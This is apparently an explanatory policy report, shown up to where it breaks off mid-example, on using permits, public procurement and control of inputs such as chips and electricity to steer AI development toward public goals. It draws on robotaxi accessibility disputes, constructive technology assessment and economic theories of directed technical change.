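# Using permits, public purchasing and access conditions to steer AI toward public goals

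## What steering AI through permits, purchasing and access means

Steering AI through permits, purchasing and access means attaching conditions to things that AI developers need and that governments control. A driverless taxi service cannot lawfully operate without a permit. A company that makes diagnostic software wants to sell it to hospitals, which get a large part of their income from public insurance. Anyone who trains a large AI model needs chips, data, land for data centres and a great deal of electricity, and public authorities have some say over all of these.

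Most such terms exist to protect people from harm. The more contested idea is that terms could also change AI's trajectory, meaning the direction in which it develops and which uses, designs and abilities get investment. A government might want this to advance a public goal, an aim for society as a whole such as access for disabled people, good jobs or lower emissions. The ambition is older than today's AI. Constructive technology assessment, a Dutch and Danish approach, has for decades brought users and affected groups into the design of technologies that can still change.

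### Safety conditions and steering conditions

A steering condition requires a product or its maker to advance a public goal beyond safety. For example, a rule might require a fleet of robotaxis (self-driving taxis) to serve wheelchair users. A rule that robotaxis must not hit pedestrians is instead a safety condition, because it requires that a product not cause a stated harm. A fleet could operate without crashes and still have no cars that wheelchair users can board.

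A safety condition usually requires a company to go further in a direction it already has some reason to take, because crashes lose the operator money, riders and goodwill. The market alone gives the operator little reason to meet a steering condition such as wheelchair service, which needs a more expensive vehicle for a small share of riders. Somebody also has to decide how many accessible cars are enough and how long a rider may wait for one, and those numbers are harder to agree on than a target of zero pedestrian deaths.

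Disputes over access are already happening. *Waymo's Nevada Rollout Violates Accessibility Law, Disability Activist Claims* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports one such complaint against Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, which responded that it plans to comply.

Some rules could be read as either safety or employment measures. *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a proposed city ordinance that would put human "safety monitors" in robotaxis and guarantee them at least the minimum wage. The job title suggests that the aim is safety, but the wage guarantee suggests that it is employment. One way to classify such rules is to ask what evidence would make them unnecessary. Better software would weaken the case for monitors if their purpose is to catch driving errors, but not if it is to preserve paid work in taxis. The ordinance may well have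 supporters with each aim, which is partly why it is hard to classify.

The distinction between steering conditions and safety rules depends on what they require, regardless of how much they change. A strict safety rule can redirect a whole industry, while a steering condition can have no effect.

### Three points of control

Permits give governments their strongest control over AI developers, because a developer that refuses the terms cannot lawfully offer its product in that market. The threat carries more weight over a larger territory. A company may decide it can do without a single city, but a national regulator can shut it out of a whole country. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) proposes a licensing scheme for AI modeled on the American agencies that certify aircraft, approve drugs and license nuclear plants. Such agencies have the most leverage before launch, because once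 many people depend on a product, withdrawing permission harms them as well as the company.

Public purchasing, also called procurement, is the buying of goods and services by government. As Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) note in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, procurement rules can turn a government's expectations into a condition of selling to the state. A developer that refuses can still sell to other customers, so the influence of these rules depends on how much of the market the government accounts for. In the United States, government insurance programmes paid 43 percent of the $4.9 trillion spent on health care in 2023, according to The Hamilton Project (2026), an economic policy programme at the Brookings Institution. Public money covers 92 percent of spending on primary and secondary schools. A company that makes classroom software would therefore have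 few customers left if it rejected public terms, while a company with a popular general-purpose chatbot might lose little business.

The same paper gives the precedent of electronic health records. In 2009 Congress offered hospitals payments, backed by penalties, for adopting them, and within a decade the share of hospitals that had them rose from about 10 percent to nearly all. This is good evidence that public money can spread a product quickly, but the adoption figures do not show whether the money also changed what vendors built.

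A company that refuses a government buyer can also lose more than the contract. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that after the AI company Anthropic tried to negotiate the terms for serving the Pentagon's classified systems, the administration went to federal court to defend labelling the company a "supply chain risk". The Center is a persistent critic of this administration, but other developers could watch the dispute and draw their own conclusions about bargaining with the government.

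Access to scarce inputs is the last point of control. A developer that is refused access either cannot build or must take a slower and more expensive route, such as moving to another country, using a weaker grid or training a smaller model. Computing power is the input that governments can most easily monitor. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports that a handful of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and that most of the world's AI computing capacity sits in relatively few large data centres. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to keep the ability to halt AI development, and notes that steering it would require largely the same machinery. By steering, though, Barnett mostly means measures such as requiring particular safety techniques in training. According to the paper, training a frontier model, one at or near the highest level of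 general ability at the time, may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a single cluster of a few chips can then run it. Conditions on computing power are therefore much less effective after training than during it.

Governments can provide inputs as well as withhold them. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) lists models that European teams trained mainly on grants of public supercomputer time, including CroissantLLM for French and Poro for Finnish. The main efforts had concentrated on English and given those languages less attention. The grants produced models that the market had been slow to supply, but they split a limited budget among so many teams that none had enough computing power to build a frontier model.

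Ordinary voters may have more influence over AI's electricity supply than over its other inputs. At Davos in January 2026, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella warned that AI companies would lose "even the social permission" to use scarce energy unless their products improved things like health and education, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft CEO urges AI developers*. Nadella was talking about public patience, but a local authority could make such benefits a written condition of approving a data centre.

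### Four questions for any condition

It is easy to announce a condition and hard to know whether it did anything. Four questions separate the stages at which it can fail:

1. Did the government write the goal as a binding condition?
2. Did the company meet the condition?
3. Did the product change?
4. Did later development of the technology change?

Many public goals never become requirements. In 2020 the California Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits for robotaxi passenger service, added access for disabled people to its programme's goals but declined to set standards for accessible service, so companies had no standard to meet. Streetsblog California's *Pros and Cons of the California Public Utility Commission Decision* (2020) criticised that choice. The commission is now revising its rules, and published its *Track 1A Decision* (2026) as a proposal in September.

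A written policy commitment does not prove that anyone complied or benefited, so compliance needs separate evidence. Prabhakar and colleagues are more careful about this than much writing on AI policy. Their method for scoring the AI policies of seven countries and the European Union assesses only what the documents provide.

A company can meet a binding permit condition without changing the direction of its technology. Suppose a city gives a robotaxi company a permit on condition that wheelchair users wait no longer than fifteen minutes on average. The company hires twenty ordinary vans with ramps and human drivers from a local firm, and its app sends one whenever a wheelchair user books. The average wait is twelve minutes, which meets the condition. Wheelchair users get their rides, which may be all the city wanted. But the robotaxi still has no ramp and no way to secure a wheelchair without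 a person's help. The company's engineers have no new problem to solve, and suppliers have no new reason to invent an automatic ramp.

Existing law contains milder versions of this. According to a California Legislature analysis of bill AB 1532, the state's "Access for All" programme has required ride-hailing companies such as Uber to pay at least five cents per trip into a fund for wheelchair-accessible service. A company can meet that requirement by paying, without changing its app or ordinary cars.

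Suppose the city had instead required that one in twenty of the driverless cars themselves be able to carry a passenger in a wheelchair. The company would have had to redesign a car or buy a different one, so the product would have changed. The technology would also have changed only if the effect outlasted the permit, for example if carmakers sold accessible driverless vehicles in cities with no such rule, or if research money moved into machines that secure a wheelchair without help.

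That last effect is the hardest to establish because it depends on what would have happened without the condition. An example in the Hamilton Project paper shows the difficulty, though the paper uses it for another purpose. Food couriers in China have to telephone customers to get into buildings, which put couriers with hearing impairments at a disadvantage. In 2024, developers at one delivery platform noticed this and added a voice chatbot that converts speech to text and back, and the gap in customer reviews between these couriers and their colleagues closed. The account mentions no government requirement, but if a ministry had issued one the month before, the requirement would probably have been credited with the improvement. Convincing evidence has to compare companies or places that faced a condition with similar ones that did not.

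With technology forcing, a government sets a requirement that existing technology cannot yet meet, so firms must develop new technology to comply. The regulated companies may miss the deadline, but the work they paid for may still change what everyone builds later.

### Who wants what

In *Building pro-worker AI*, the economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) make the best-known case for steering. They want policy to favour AI that makes human skills more valuable, and think the market will build too little of it because developers and their customers expect a better return from automation. The steering they propose is mild. Of their nine policy directions, the ones closest to a steering condition concern what public health and education programmes buy and reimburse. None would make a model's release depend on what it does for workers. The full paper suggests one limit on deployment,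 for insufficiently tested AI that could put workers at risk, but that is a safety condition.

Others want permits for safety only. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a gradual path in which developers would first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a case that a run is acceptably safe, and eventually perhaps wait for approval, as rocket launch operators do.

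A third camp opposes all advance permission. In May 2026 the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warned that a regulatory choke point will "inevitably become a tool of political power", and preferred the voluntary testing that AI companies already do with the Commerce Department. A related objection also applies to purchasing. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), which draws on the economist Joshua Gans, argues that technology's effects on jobs result from millions of business decisions that no plan made in Washington can direct.

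The remaining group prefers changing prices or building things publicly. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) examine taxes that could discourage harmful activity, spread its costs and pay for regulators, but they concede that the activity is hard to measure and can move elsewhere. Tan and colleagues want public institutions to fund and run AI infrastructure. Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in *Steering Technological Progress*, take a position between this group and the advocates of steering. In their model, steering is more valuable where safety nets work badly, but redistribution is the better policy once technology has devalued labour past a certain point.

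### Why the question became practical in 2026

The United States has no formal permit for AI models to which conditions could be attached, but in June 2026 the government still influenced access to them. President Trump's order of June 2, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary framework for showing the government the most capable models before release and expressly withheld authority for mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls on two Anthropic models, which made them unavailable to the public. By the end of the month, OpenAI was limiting the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

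Critics call this de facto licensing, including the left-leaning Center for American Progress and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, in *What Should Be Done* (2026). The White House disputes that description. An official told CNBC, in a report reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that the government does not approve private companies' releases.

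The government intervened out of concern for security, above all the models' skill at hacking, so its requests belong with safety conditions. The closest it came to steering was a passage in the June order about helping rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. That passage instructs federal officials but does not bind developers. Outsiders cannot tell whether the framework that followed in August goes further, because the administration had still not published it when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reviewed it in October.

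## Theory from technology studies: constructive technology assessment

Anyone who attaches a condition to a technology has to choose when to write it, and there may be no good time. The British historian of science David Collingridge described this problem in 1980. While a technology is young, a government can change it cheaply but knows too little about its effects to say what should change. Once the effects are clear, Collingridge wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

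Suppose a robotaxi company has thirty test cars. It can still change the doors by redrawing a prototype, but the city does not yet know whether wheelchair users will struggle most with the doors, the kerb or the straps. Once ten thousand cars are on the road, the city knows, but acting on that knowledge means refitting or replacing the fleet.

Regulation can succeed because Collingridge's dilemma does not hold everywhere. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the environmental lawyer Edward Parson separates the dilemma into two requirements: enough knowledge to choose a remedy and enough control to impose it. Regulators have done well where a new product causes harm in a familiar way, as when a novel engine emits gases that chemists already understand. They have also done well with nuclear power and civil aviation, where knowledge was weaker but competent organisations ran standardised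 equipment with several layers of precaution. Regulators have struggled more where nobody had recognised how the harm could occur, as with ozone-depleting chemicals, and where the effects depend on how people use a product, as with smartphones. Technologies that the public groups under one name are even harder to regulate, and Parson counts AI among them.

Parson writes about risk, but the same distinction helps with public goals. An access condition, for example, is much safer to write early than an employment condition. A city needs no research to know that a wheelchair user cannot climb into an ordinary car, but the effect of a new AI product on jobs depends on what thousands of employers do with it, so an early employment condition would rest largely on guesswork.

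Recent work on AI mostly stresses the danger of waiting. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) links Collingridge's dilemma to the "pacing problem", the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technical change. According to *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025), an early measure based on little information may prevent a harm that a better-informed measure would come too late to stop. To address the dilemma, *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) proposes either keeping regulation flexible enough to change quickly or studying in advance the futures that a technology could bring about.

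Collingridge also proposed remedies, and Genus and Stirling complain that later writers neglect some of them, such as keeping several technical options open. The best known is to prefer technologies that society can correct. Collingridge measured this by "control cost", the cost of correcting a decision that turns out to be mistaken, and warned against technologies with long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure. A large AI data centre has all four traits, but the hospital software that runs in it may have none, so a government can tolerate more mistakes in the conditions it sets for the software.

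### Two tracks

Constructive technology assessment (CTA) tackles the dilemma by changing who takes part in design. It challenges what the Dutch historian of technology Johan Schot, in the encyclopedia entry *Constructive Technology Assessment*, calls the dual-track approach. On the promotion track, laboratories and companies develop technologies with little need to consider social effects. On the regulation track, public bodies limit how people may use the results but do not try to steer the research. The people who will live with a technology therefore encounter it only after the main choices are fixed, when Collingridge expected change to be expensive.

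The best-known body for older forms of technology assessment, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, studied the likely effects of technologies and set out policy options for legislators until Congress abolished it in the 1990s. Constructive technology assessment (CTA) instead tries to involve users, workers, citizens and regulators in design. Its proponents observe that designers always make assumptions about who will use a product, which rules will apply and what infrastructure will exist. Technology scholars call these assumptions a script. CTA brings scripts into the open early, while other people can still object to them.

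How badly the dual track has failed is open to dispute. Schot's main evidence is that environmental regulation multiplied from the 1980s, yet many problems remained, and add-on devices such as chimney filters and catalytic converters were not enough. Parson sees remarkable success in much the same history. Societies put millions of dirty cars on the road before cleaning them up, but the controls did catch up. The two disagree partly because Parson asks whether regulators brought known risks under control, while Schot asks whether societies moved to a different way of producing and consuming. Parson's account is reassuring for a government that only wants safety conditions, but one that wants to change a technology's trajectory has more reason to listen to Schot.

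### Three strategies, and a permit's part in each

Schot and Rip (1997), in *The past and future of constructive technology assessment*, name three general strategies: technology forcing, strategic niche management and loci for alignment.

Technology forcing means setting a requirement that firms cannot yet meet. Schot (2001), in *Towards New Forms of Participatory Technology Development*, argues that it belongs in constructive technology assessment even though the parties need not talk directly, because a well-designed requirement makes developers, affected groups and regulators respond to one another at a distance. Permits suit this strategy well. A city could announce that from 2032 it will renew robotaxi permits only for fleets in which one car in ten can load and secure a wheelchair without human help. The hard part is choosing the number and the date, because if every company misses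 the target, the city must either shut down a service that people use or waive its own rule, and companies know this. Estimating how often firms meet such requirements takes statistical evidence, which this theory does not provide.

Strategic niche management means setting up protected spaces in which a technology, its users' habits and the rules around it can develop together. *Strategic niche management and sustainable innovation journeys* (Schot and Geels) reviews ten years of research on the approach, which began from the assumption that well-made niches would become building blocks for wider social change. A permit can create such a space by allowing a small service under relaxed rules, as in robotaxi trials and in regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI products under a regulator's supervision. But a city learns only about what a trial is designed to test, so a robotaxi trial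 that records only collisions will teach it nothing about wheelchair access. *Achieving Global Climate and Environmental Goals by Governmental Regulatory Targeting* (Ashford and Hall, 2018) compares niche management with a more direct alternative, in which government aims its regulation at the goal itself.

Loci for alignment are places where the makers of a technology meet the people it affects. Van den Ende, Mulder and colleagues (1998), in *Traditional and modern Technology Assessment*, give an example from a Dutch study of car recycling carried out around 1990. Car designers wanted new materials to make vehicles lighter, but these materials made it harder for dismantling firms to recover parts and materials they could reuse. The two groups belonged to separate networks, and bringing them into contact and adapting the design process helped towards a solution. A permit could create a similar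 meeting place by requiring a company to show its designs to a panel of disabled riders before ordering vehicles and to answer the panel's objections in writing, though it could not make the company accept those objections.

### How to tell whether the process works

Schot judges a CTA process by anticipation, reflexivity and social learning.

Anticipation means looking for social effects early and continuing to look, because many appear only once a technology is in use. It requires both designers and users to take part. In 1995 residents of Groningen held four workshops on the city's traffic congestion and produced several workable ideas, but the traffic engineers did not attend. Schot regards this as a failure of CTA, despite the good ideas, because designers and users could not react to each other.

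Reflexivity is the ability to treat a technical choice and its social consequences as one decision. Controversy can be a good sign, because it brings out the assumptions in each side's script. Schot warns that attempts to settle disputes often undo reflexivity by separating the "technical facts" from the social questions, so that people go back to treating them as two decisions.

Social learning takes place at two levels. First-order learning improves a design to better meet what users want and regulators require. In second-order learning, people question those wants and requirements. Robotaxi engineers who find out how wide a ramp must be have done first-order learning. If they also notice that many disabled riders relied on a driver to help them from the front door, they may start to doubt that a taxi trip begins at the kerb. This is second-order learning, and it could lead to a very different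 service.

Schot's encyclopedia entry states that broader participation is better only where the process leaves room for all three criteria.

### The Dutch record

Schot applies the criteria to three Dutch cases, none of them flattering throughout.

CTA was first based at the Netherlands Organisation for Technology Assessment, which the Dutch government set up in 1986. The organisation funded research on CTA and recommended that every technology subsidy programme spend at least 1 percent of its money on impact studies. It also launched PRISMA, a project to bring cleaner technology into firms. Schot judges that PRISMA had substantial effects: some firms began to consider the environment during design, and ministries shifted their support from cleaning up pollution to preventing it. But the project drifted towards small, easy changes and did not produce more radical designs, which would have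 involved environmental groups and users. In 1992 an evaluation concluded that the organisation should serve Parliament and public debate instead. Renamed the Rathenau Institute, it moved to events such as a three-day conference in 1993 at which 15 lay people questioned experts about transgenic animals. CTA became a sideline because the institute had a different client, so its decline there is little evidence of whether the method worked.

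The Dutch Sustainable Technology Programme, which began in 1993, included CTA in its plans from the start. It assumed that meeting consumer demand over the next 50 years would require production and consumption to become 10 to 50 times more eco-efficient. Users and citizens were supposed to help define needs and solutions, but most projects did not involve them. Managers felt they had to produce promising options quickly to attract businesses, the only source of long-term funding, and many of them believed the problems were purely technical.

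One project did follow the method, to study whether new protein foods could replace some meat. It brought together Unilever and other companies, universities, supermarkets, ministries, consumer groups and environmental groups. After three meetings the participants agreed on minimum standards for meat substitutes. An evaluation led researchers to focus more on taste and texture, which the developers had neglected, and several of the firms and universities started new research programmes. Yet the participants never discussed the value people place on meat, so Schot finds no second-order learning, and CTA did not continue into the research that followed.

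In 1996 the cabinet, which had recently forced through an unpopular freight railway, tried a more open way of planning a large expansion of Rotterdam harbour, though the process was not called constructive technology assessment. It reserved a year for public debate on whether the expansion was needed. Participants' estimates of the extra land required ranged from zero to 2,000 hectares. The organisers concluded that participants generally agreed on a shortage of about 1,000 hectares by 2018, but the non-governmental organisations rejected that figure and argued that harbour companies were using their existing land badly. The government decided to build, but it also ordered measures and studies on moving some polluting activities out of the harbour, which Schot believes would never have happened without the open process. Many senior officials and industry representatives stayed away from the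 open discussions and commented afterwards. Of the participants who answered a survey, 71 percent thought citizens had had little influence.

The first two cases produced no binding conditions, and in the harbour case the government decided for itself what to adopt. The protein research is the best evidence that later development changed, but Schot does not compare the participating firms with firms that did not take part, and some of that research might have happened anyway. Schot helped develop CTA and had reason to present it well, so the reports of its failures are more believable than the reports of its success.

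### Goals that emerge and goals that a permit fixes

Participants in the harbour debate could ask whether Rotterdam needed an expansion, because nobody had yet decided. A permit, by contrast, states its demand at the outset. Schot holds that participants in CTA work out what is desirable as they go, and that a wind energy project, for example, does not count as CTA merely because it serves a good cause. Van den Ende and colleagues similarly contrast CTA, which aims at a shared view of the problem, with older technology assessment, which mostly helped governments enforce specific solutions to problems that governments had defined. By this standard, a rule that one robotaxi in twenty must carry wheelchairs is a steering condition, but it leaves participants little to decide.

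One way round this is for the permit to require the company to work with affected groups, while leaving the outcome open. But the company could easily meet this condition without changing its product, by holding the meetings, filing the minutes and building the car it had already planned. Parson notes that environmental impact assessment, which governments meant to guide decisions, has often become little more than a set of procedures.

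Staged permits are more promising. A city might first allow fifty cars on condition that the company runs trials with wheelchair users and shares the results. The city would then use those results to set an access requirement for five hundred cars, and review that requirement before lifting the cap on the fleet. This deals with both halves of Collingridge's dilemma. The city knows more when it sets the requirement, and it still has some control because the company needs approval to grow. Parson similarly argues that when governments adopt risk controls in ignorance, they must be able to tighten, loosen or change the scope of those controls as they gain experience.

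It does not remove the tension, though. A company that expects the trial to determine its future obligations has a reason to make wheelchair access look difficult. Revisable rules can suit a protected trial, but they also weaken technology forcing. A supplier will invest in an automatic wheelchair restraint only if it believes the requirement will still apply when the product is ready, and it has less reason to believe this when the rule is easier to loosen.

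Revising a permit also achieves little if nobody can change the product. Schot describes a waste disposal site whose design allowed later changes to reduce risk, which gave engineers and local groups time to negotiate what "safe" meant. For a robotaxi, an early permit condition might require the floor and door frame to leave space for a ramp, even before anyone has decided how many cars need one. This costs far less than putting a ramp in every car, and ramps can still be added later.

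Someone also has to revise the terms, and Parson admits that adaptable controls give technical agencies more power and raise questions about accountability and the rights of the companies concerned. If the regulator and the company renegotiate between themselves, a flexible permit will give the public no more say than before. Probably the best compromise is to fix the goal and the review dates in public at the start, use the trials to set the numbers, and give affected groups a formal place at each review.

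### Objections

The most damaging criticism of CTA concerns power. In the Dutch cases, firms and senior officials could stay away, and programme managers gave way to the businesses whose money they needed. Genus and Stirling find that the wider literature on responsible innovation also offers little on power among participants. Firms have their own reasons to take part only where the public goal and their interests coincide. The protein developers, for instance, learned that they had neglected taste, which they would otherwise have found out from unsold products. But wheelchair access usually costs an operator more than it earns, so something has to compel the operator. A permit is one of the few tools that can, so CTA may depend on permits more than they depend on it.

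There is little evidence on CTA's outcomes. Schot argues that CTA should produce more desirable effects and fewer undesirable ones, because design becomes more transparent and affected people become better at negotiating. This expectation is reasonable, but the three criteria assess the quality of a process and cannot show that its products are better. Schot defends this focus on process by arguing that nobody can predict social effects well enough to fix the right outcome in advance. Genus and Stirling similarly read Collingridge as calling for accountability through present qualities such as openness and reversibility. These arguments justify assessing the process during design, but not the lack of any later comparison between products that went through CTA and similar ones that did not. Such a comparison would be possible once the products were on sale.

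Genus and Stirling conclude that in CTA the views of citizens can become "secondary (even 'tertiary')" to those of firms, scientists and officials. Levidow, writing about European public exercises on farm biotechnology in *Democratising Agri-Biotechnology* (2022), traces public suspicion to governments that promoted particular technologies as if they were objective necessities. Some participants tried to widen the discussion to alternative futures. An invitation to discuss how to introduce a technology offers much less to someone who doubts that it should be introduced. Genus (2005), in *On constructive technology assessment and limitations on public participation in technology assessment*, still considers CTA promising and proposes rebuilding it around democratic principles. Collingridge never explained how to decide who counts as affected. Permit law must at least specify who may comment,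 who may appeal and who may inspect the company's reports.

### AI so far

People have begun to run exercises of this type on AI, usually under other names. *Anticipating Moral and Economic Considerations, Opportunities, and Potential Frictions for AI* (Schilder, Keyser and colleagues, 2026) reports a Dutch team's exercise on medical imaging, which the team describes as responsible innovation. In June 2024, 17 people met for three hours to imagine radiology in 2040. They included radiologists, laboratory technicians, clinical researchers, industry employees, a technology developer and two patient representatives. The organisers asked them to picture a future in which hospitals had already adopted AI, so that practical hurdles would not dominate the discussion. This freed the participants to talk about values, but it also excluded the question of whether to adopt AI. The workshop produced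 seven themes, among them trust, responsibility for decisions, privacy and whether regulation is a requirement or a restriction. These could help a hospital write purchasing terms, but turning them into design changes would take much more work.

Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026), in *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, explore citizen juries as an alternative to expert-led AI ethics, which they think often excludes the people algorithms affect. The International Panel on Social Progress has a working group on *Steering technological change* whose coordinators include Sheila Jasanoff, a leading scholar of technology and society. Its outline includes generative AI and plans for reports and perhaps digital tools for democratic steering, but no results yet.

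Developers can change a model's behaviour after release much more easily than the Dutch harbour planners could move a quay, so affected groups may have more time to secure changes. That advantage shrinks as hospitals, schools and employers reorganise their work around a product, and it largely disappears for models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

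## Theory from economics: when a condition redirects innovation

A permit can oblige a company to serve disabled riders, but the company still decides what its engineers work on next. Economists have a theory of how companies make that decision, which they can use to estimate how much of a market a condition must cover before a company changes its plans.

### How companies choose what to invent

In the theory of directed technical change, the direction of technology results from many separate decisions about profit. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, has developed the theory since the 1990s. *Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023) sets out a version with two technologies that do similar jobs, such as petrol and electric cars, and a limited number of scientists who can work on either.

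Scientists go to whichever technology offers the larger reward for a new invention. That reward depends on how many people will buy the technology or work with it, on the markup (the gap between a product's price and its production cost), and on the cost of other inputs. If petrol becomes more expensive, drivers buy fewer petrol cars, so a better petrol engine has fewer customers and some engineers move to batteries. A permit condition that closes part of the market to one design similarly reduces what anyone can earn from improving that design.

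The strength of the effect depends on how easily buyers can swap one technology for the other. Petrol and electric cars are close substitutes, so the better one takes most of the sales, which makes improving it even more rewarding. But every car needs both an engine and brakes. If brakes lag behind, better brakes become more valuable than better engines, and research shifts back to brakes.

Early leads persist because research builds on earlier research. Suppose a year's work by one team improves whatever it works on by a tenth. If petrol engines have reached a quality of 100 and electric ones 20, the team adds 10 by working on petrol and only 2 by working on electricity. It chooses petrol, and the gap grows from 80 to 90. The next team has slightly more reason to choose petrol, since it would add 11 there and still only 2 in electricity. Carmakers seem to behave like this. *Carbon Taxes,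 Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, by Aghion and co-authors, found that a firm's past patents influence whether its next ones are clean or dirty.

Because research tends to continue in the direction it has already taken, governments have a reason to act early and can, in principle, eventually stop intervening. Acemoglu and three co-authors argued in 2012 that where clean and dirty technologies are close enough substitutes, temporary taxes and subsidies can permanently redirect research, because scientists have little reason to switch back once the clean technology has caught up. If governments delay, they have to intervene for longer, since the dirty technology keeps improving in the meantime.

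Donald (2025), in *Spillovers and the Direction of Innovation*, finds that knowledge passing from one technology to another can let the one that is behind catch up without a "big push" from government. Makers of electric cars, for instance, drew on batteries that other companies had developed for laptops and phones. Spillovers are probably large in AI, where developers adapt the same general models to many uses, so a late start in one use may matter less than it did for engines.

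### Why the market might choose badly

None of this shows that private research goes in the wrong direction, but Acemoglu gives five reasons why it might. A technology may do damage that its maker does not pay for, as fossil fuels do. Companies favour products with high markups. Bristol Myers Squibb marketed the melanoma drug Yervoy at $120,000 for four doses that extend life by about four months, while preventive medicine appears to carry lower markups. Researchers may chase problems that win prestige, markets do not account for effects on inequality, and companies may fail to coordinate on a better alternative.

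Acemoglu concentrates on the first two because economists can, in principle, measure them. An official who knows the size of a harm can correct for it without guessing which invention will succeed. Older industrial policy rested on the broader claim that governments could spot the promising sectors themselves.

The main worry with AI is automation that replaces workers for little gain. Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour and could earn $20 in the next best job. A machine that does the work for $25 an hour saves the employer $5 an hour. But society spends $25 to free an hour of work worth $20 elsewhere, so it loses $5. Acemoglu calls this "so-so automation", meaning technology good enough for firms to adopt but "not so good as to have a meaningful impact on productivity" (quoted in Harré, *From Firms to Computation*, 2025).

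Acemoglu made the wider argument with Simon Johnson in their 2023 book *Power and Progress*, and they updated it in the 2026 paper with David Autor on pro-worker AI. The paper describes three hypothetical AI tools for aircraft mechanics. One guides an untrained person through each repair, so airlines no longer need to pay for a mechanic's skill. Another helps trained mechanics diagnose harder faults, and a third helps them move into spacecraft maintenance. All three keep aircraft or spacecraft working, but their effects on wages differ. Acemoglu, Johnson and Autor regard only technologies that create new tasks, like the third tool, as unambiguously good for workers.

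The paper also suggests reasons why firms would neglect such tools. Managers may automate to weaken the bargaining position of well-paid workers, even if total output falls, as long as the owners' share grows enough to make up for it. Leading AI companies have built their skills and customer lists around automation, and start-ups that hope to sell to them do the same. Many AI researchers also see a machine that outperforms people at everything as the field's highest goal.

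The paper's remedies mostly work by changing incentives. Acemoglu and colleagues would tax hiring and automation equally, fund research on how people and AI can work together, and review mergers more strictly. When government buys technology, they prefer prize competitions to contracts that specify the product. Their case rests partly on the judgement that AI able to replace most human expertise is far off, and AI's progress during 2026 has made that judgement harder to defend.

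### Steering as a substitute for redistribution

The 2021 draft of Korinek and Stiglitz's paper begins with a government that can move money between people at no cost. Such a government should choose whatever technology produces the most and then compensate the losers. Steering is useful only because real governments cannot redistribute at no cost, so it may be worth giving up some output for a technology that pays poorer people better. Acemoglu's *Nobel Lecture* (2025) presents a similar choice as a frontier of the distributions of resources that a society can reach, either with its present technology or by choosing another.

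Korinek and Stiglitz's tool is a tax or subsidy on the choice of technology. Its size depends on how the technology changes the pay for each kind of work, who does that work, and how much those workers need an extra dollar compared with everyone else. Where workers and machines have to be used together, a planner who wants higher wages should improve the machines, since this raises demand for the people who run them. In a sector where customers buy about the same amount whatever the price, progress of any kind tends to reduce the demand for labour.

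The 2026 version adds that as labour loses economic value, steering should aim increasingly at human well-being and less at making workers productive. *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek's article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, proposes measures based on the theory. They include lower taxes on labour, possible taxes on technology that purely replaces workers, and a requirement that applicants for public research money assess the effect on jobs. Workers' councils would also have a say in which technologies companies adopt.

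Korinek gives the autonomous vehicle as an example of an innovation with few benefits for the workers it displaces. On that view, a robotaxi that carries wheelchair users improves access but harms drivers, and a permit office would have to decide which public goal matters more.

### Slow adoption, sector by sector

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask where and when an economy should adopt AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have very harmful uses, in which case some sectors will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes a future one less likely, so it is best to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later.

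The paper's illustrative example assumes a 20 percent chance that a disaster will ever come and a 50 percent chance that a sector cannot reverse adoption. If the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it grows 1.8 points faster, adoption should take almost 60 years, because a more capable technology would do more damage. The model also assumes that nobody learns more about the danger by using the technology. Relaxing this assumption could justify early experiments in a few sectors, according to the paper.

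Without regulation, companies adopt AI too quickly because they bear only part of the damage it does. They may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first. AI-written disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for democracy and still profitable for a social media platform. A separate tax for each sector can change the order of adoption, while a uniform tax on AI use only delays adoption everywhere. Under the paper's slower-growth numbers and its assumption about how much damage companies bear themselves, the right initial tax is about a fifth of output in a sector where a disaster would do damage worth twice output. Where the damage would be five times output, the tax takes nearly all output, effectively banning AI there.

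Where officials cannot set a tax for each sector, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest letting safer sectors decide whether to adopt the new technology and barring it from the riskiest sectors until a set date. They call this a regulatory sandbox, though the term usually refers to supervised product trials. In their model, combining the bar with a uniform tax works better than using either alone. Of the tools these economists propose, the temporary bar is the closest to a permit. It determines which sectors get AI first, but the model does not cover how people then use it.

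### A permit and two designs

A permit's effect depends on the size of the market it covers and the cost of developing a second version of the product. Suppose a robotaxi company can develop two designs. Design A is an ordinary car and would earn $100 million if the company sold its service to the whole market. Design B, which a wheelchair user can board without help, serves the public goal but would earn only $60 million. Each design costs $30 million to develop. Cities that make up a share *s* of the market then issue permits only for design B.

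The company can respond in three ways:

- **Exit:** it sells A elsewhere and leaves the permit cities, for a profit of 100(1 − *s*) − 30.
- **Side version:** it sells B in the permit cities and A everywhere else, for 100(1 − *s*) + 60*s* − 60.
- **Redirection:** it sells only B, everywhere, for 60 − 30 = 30.

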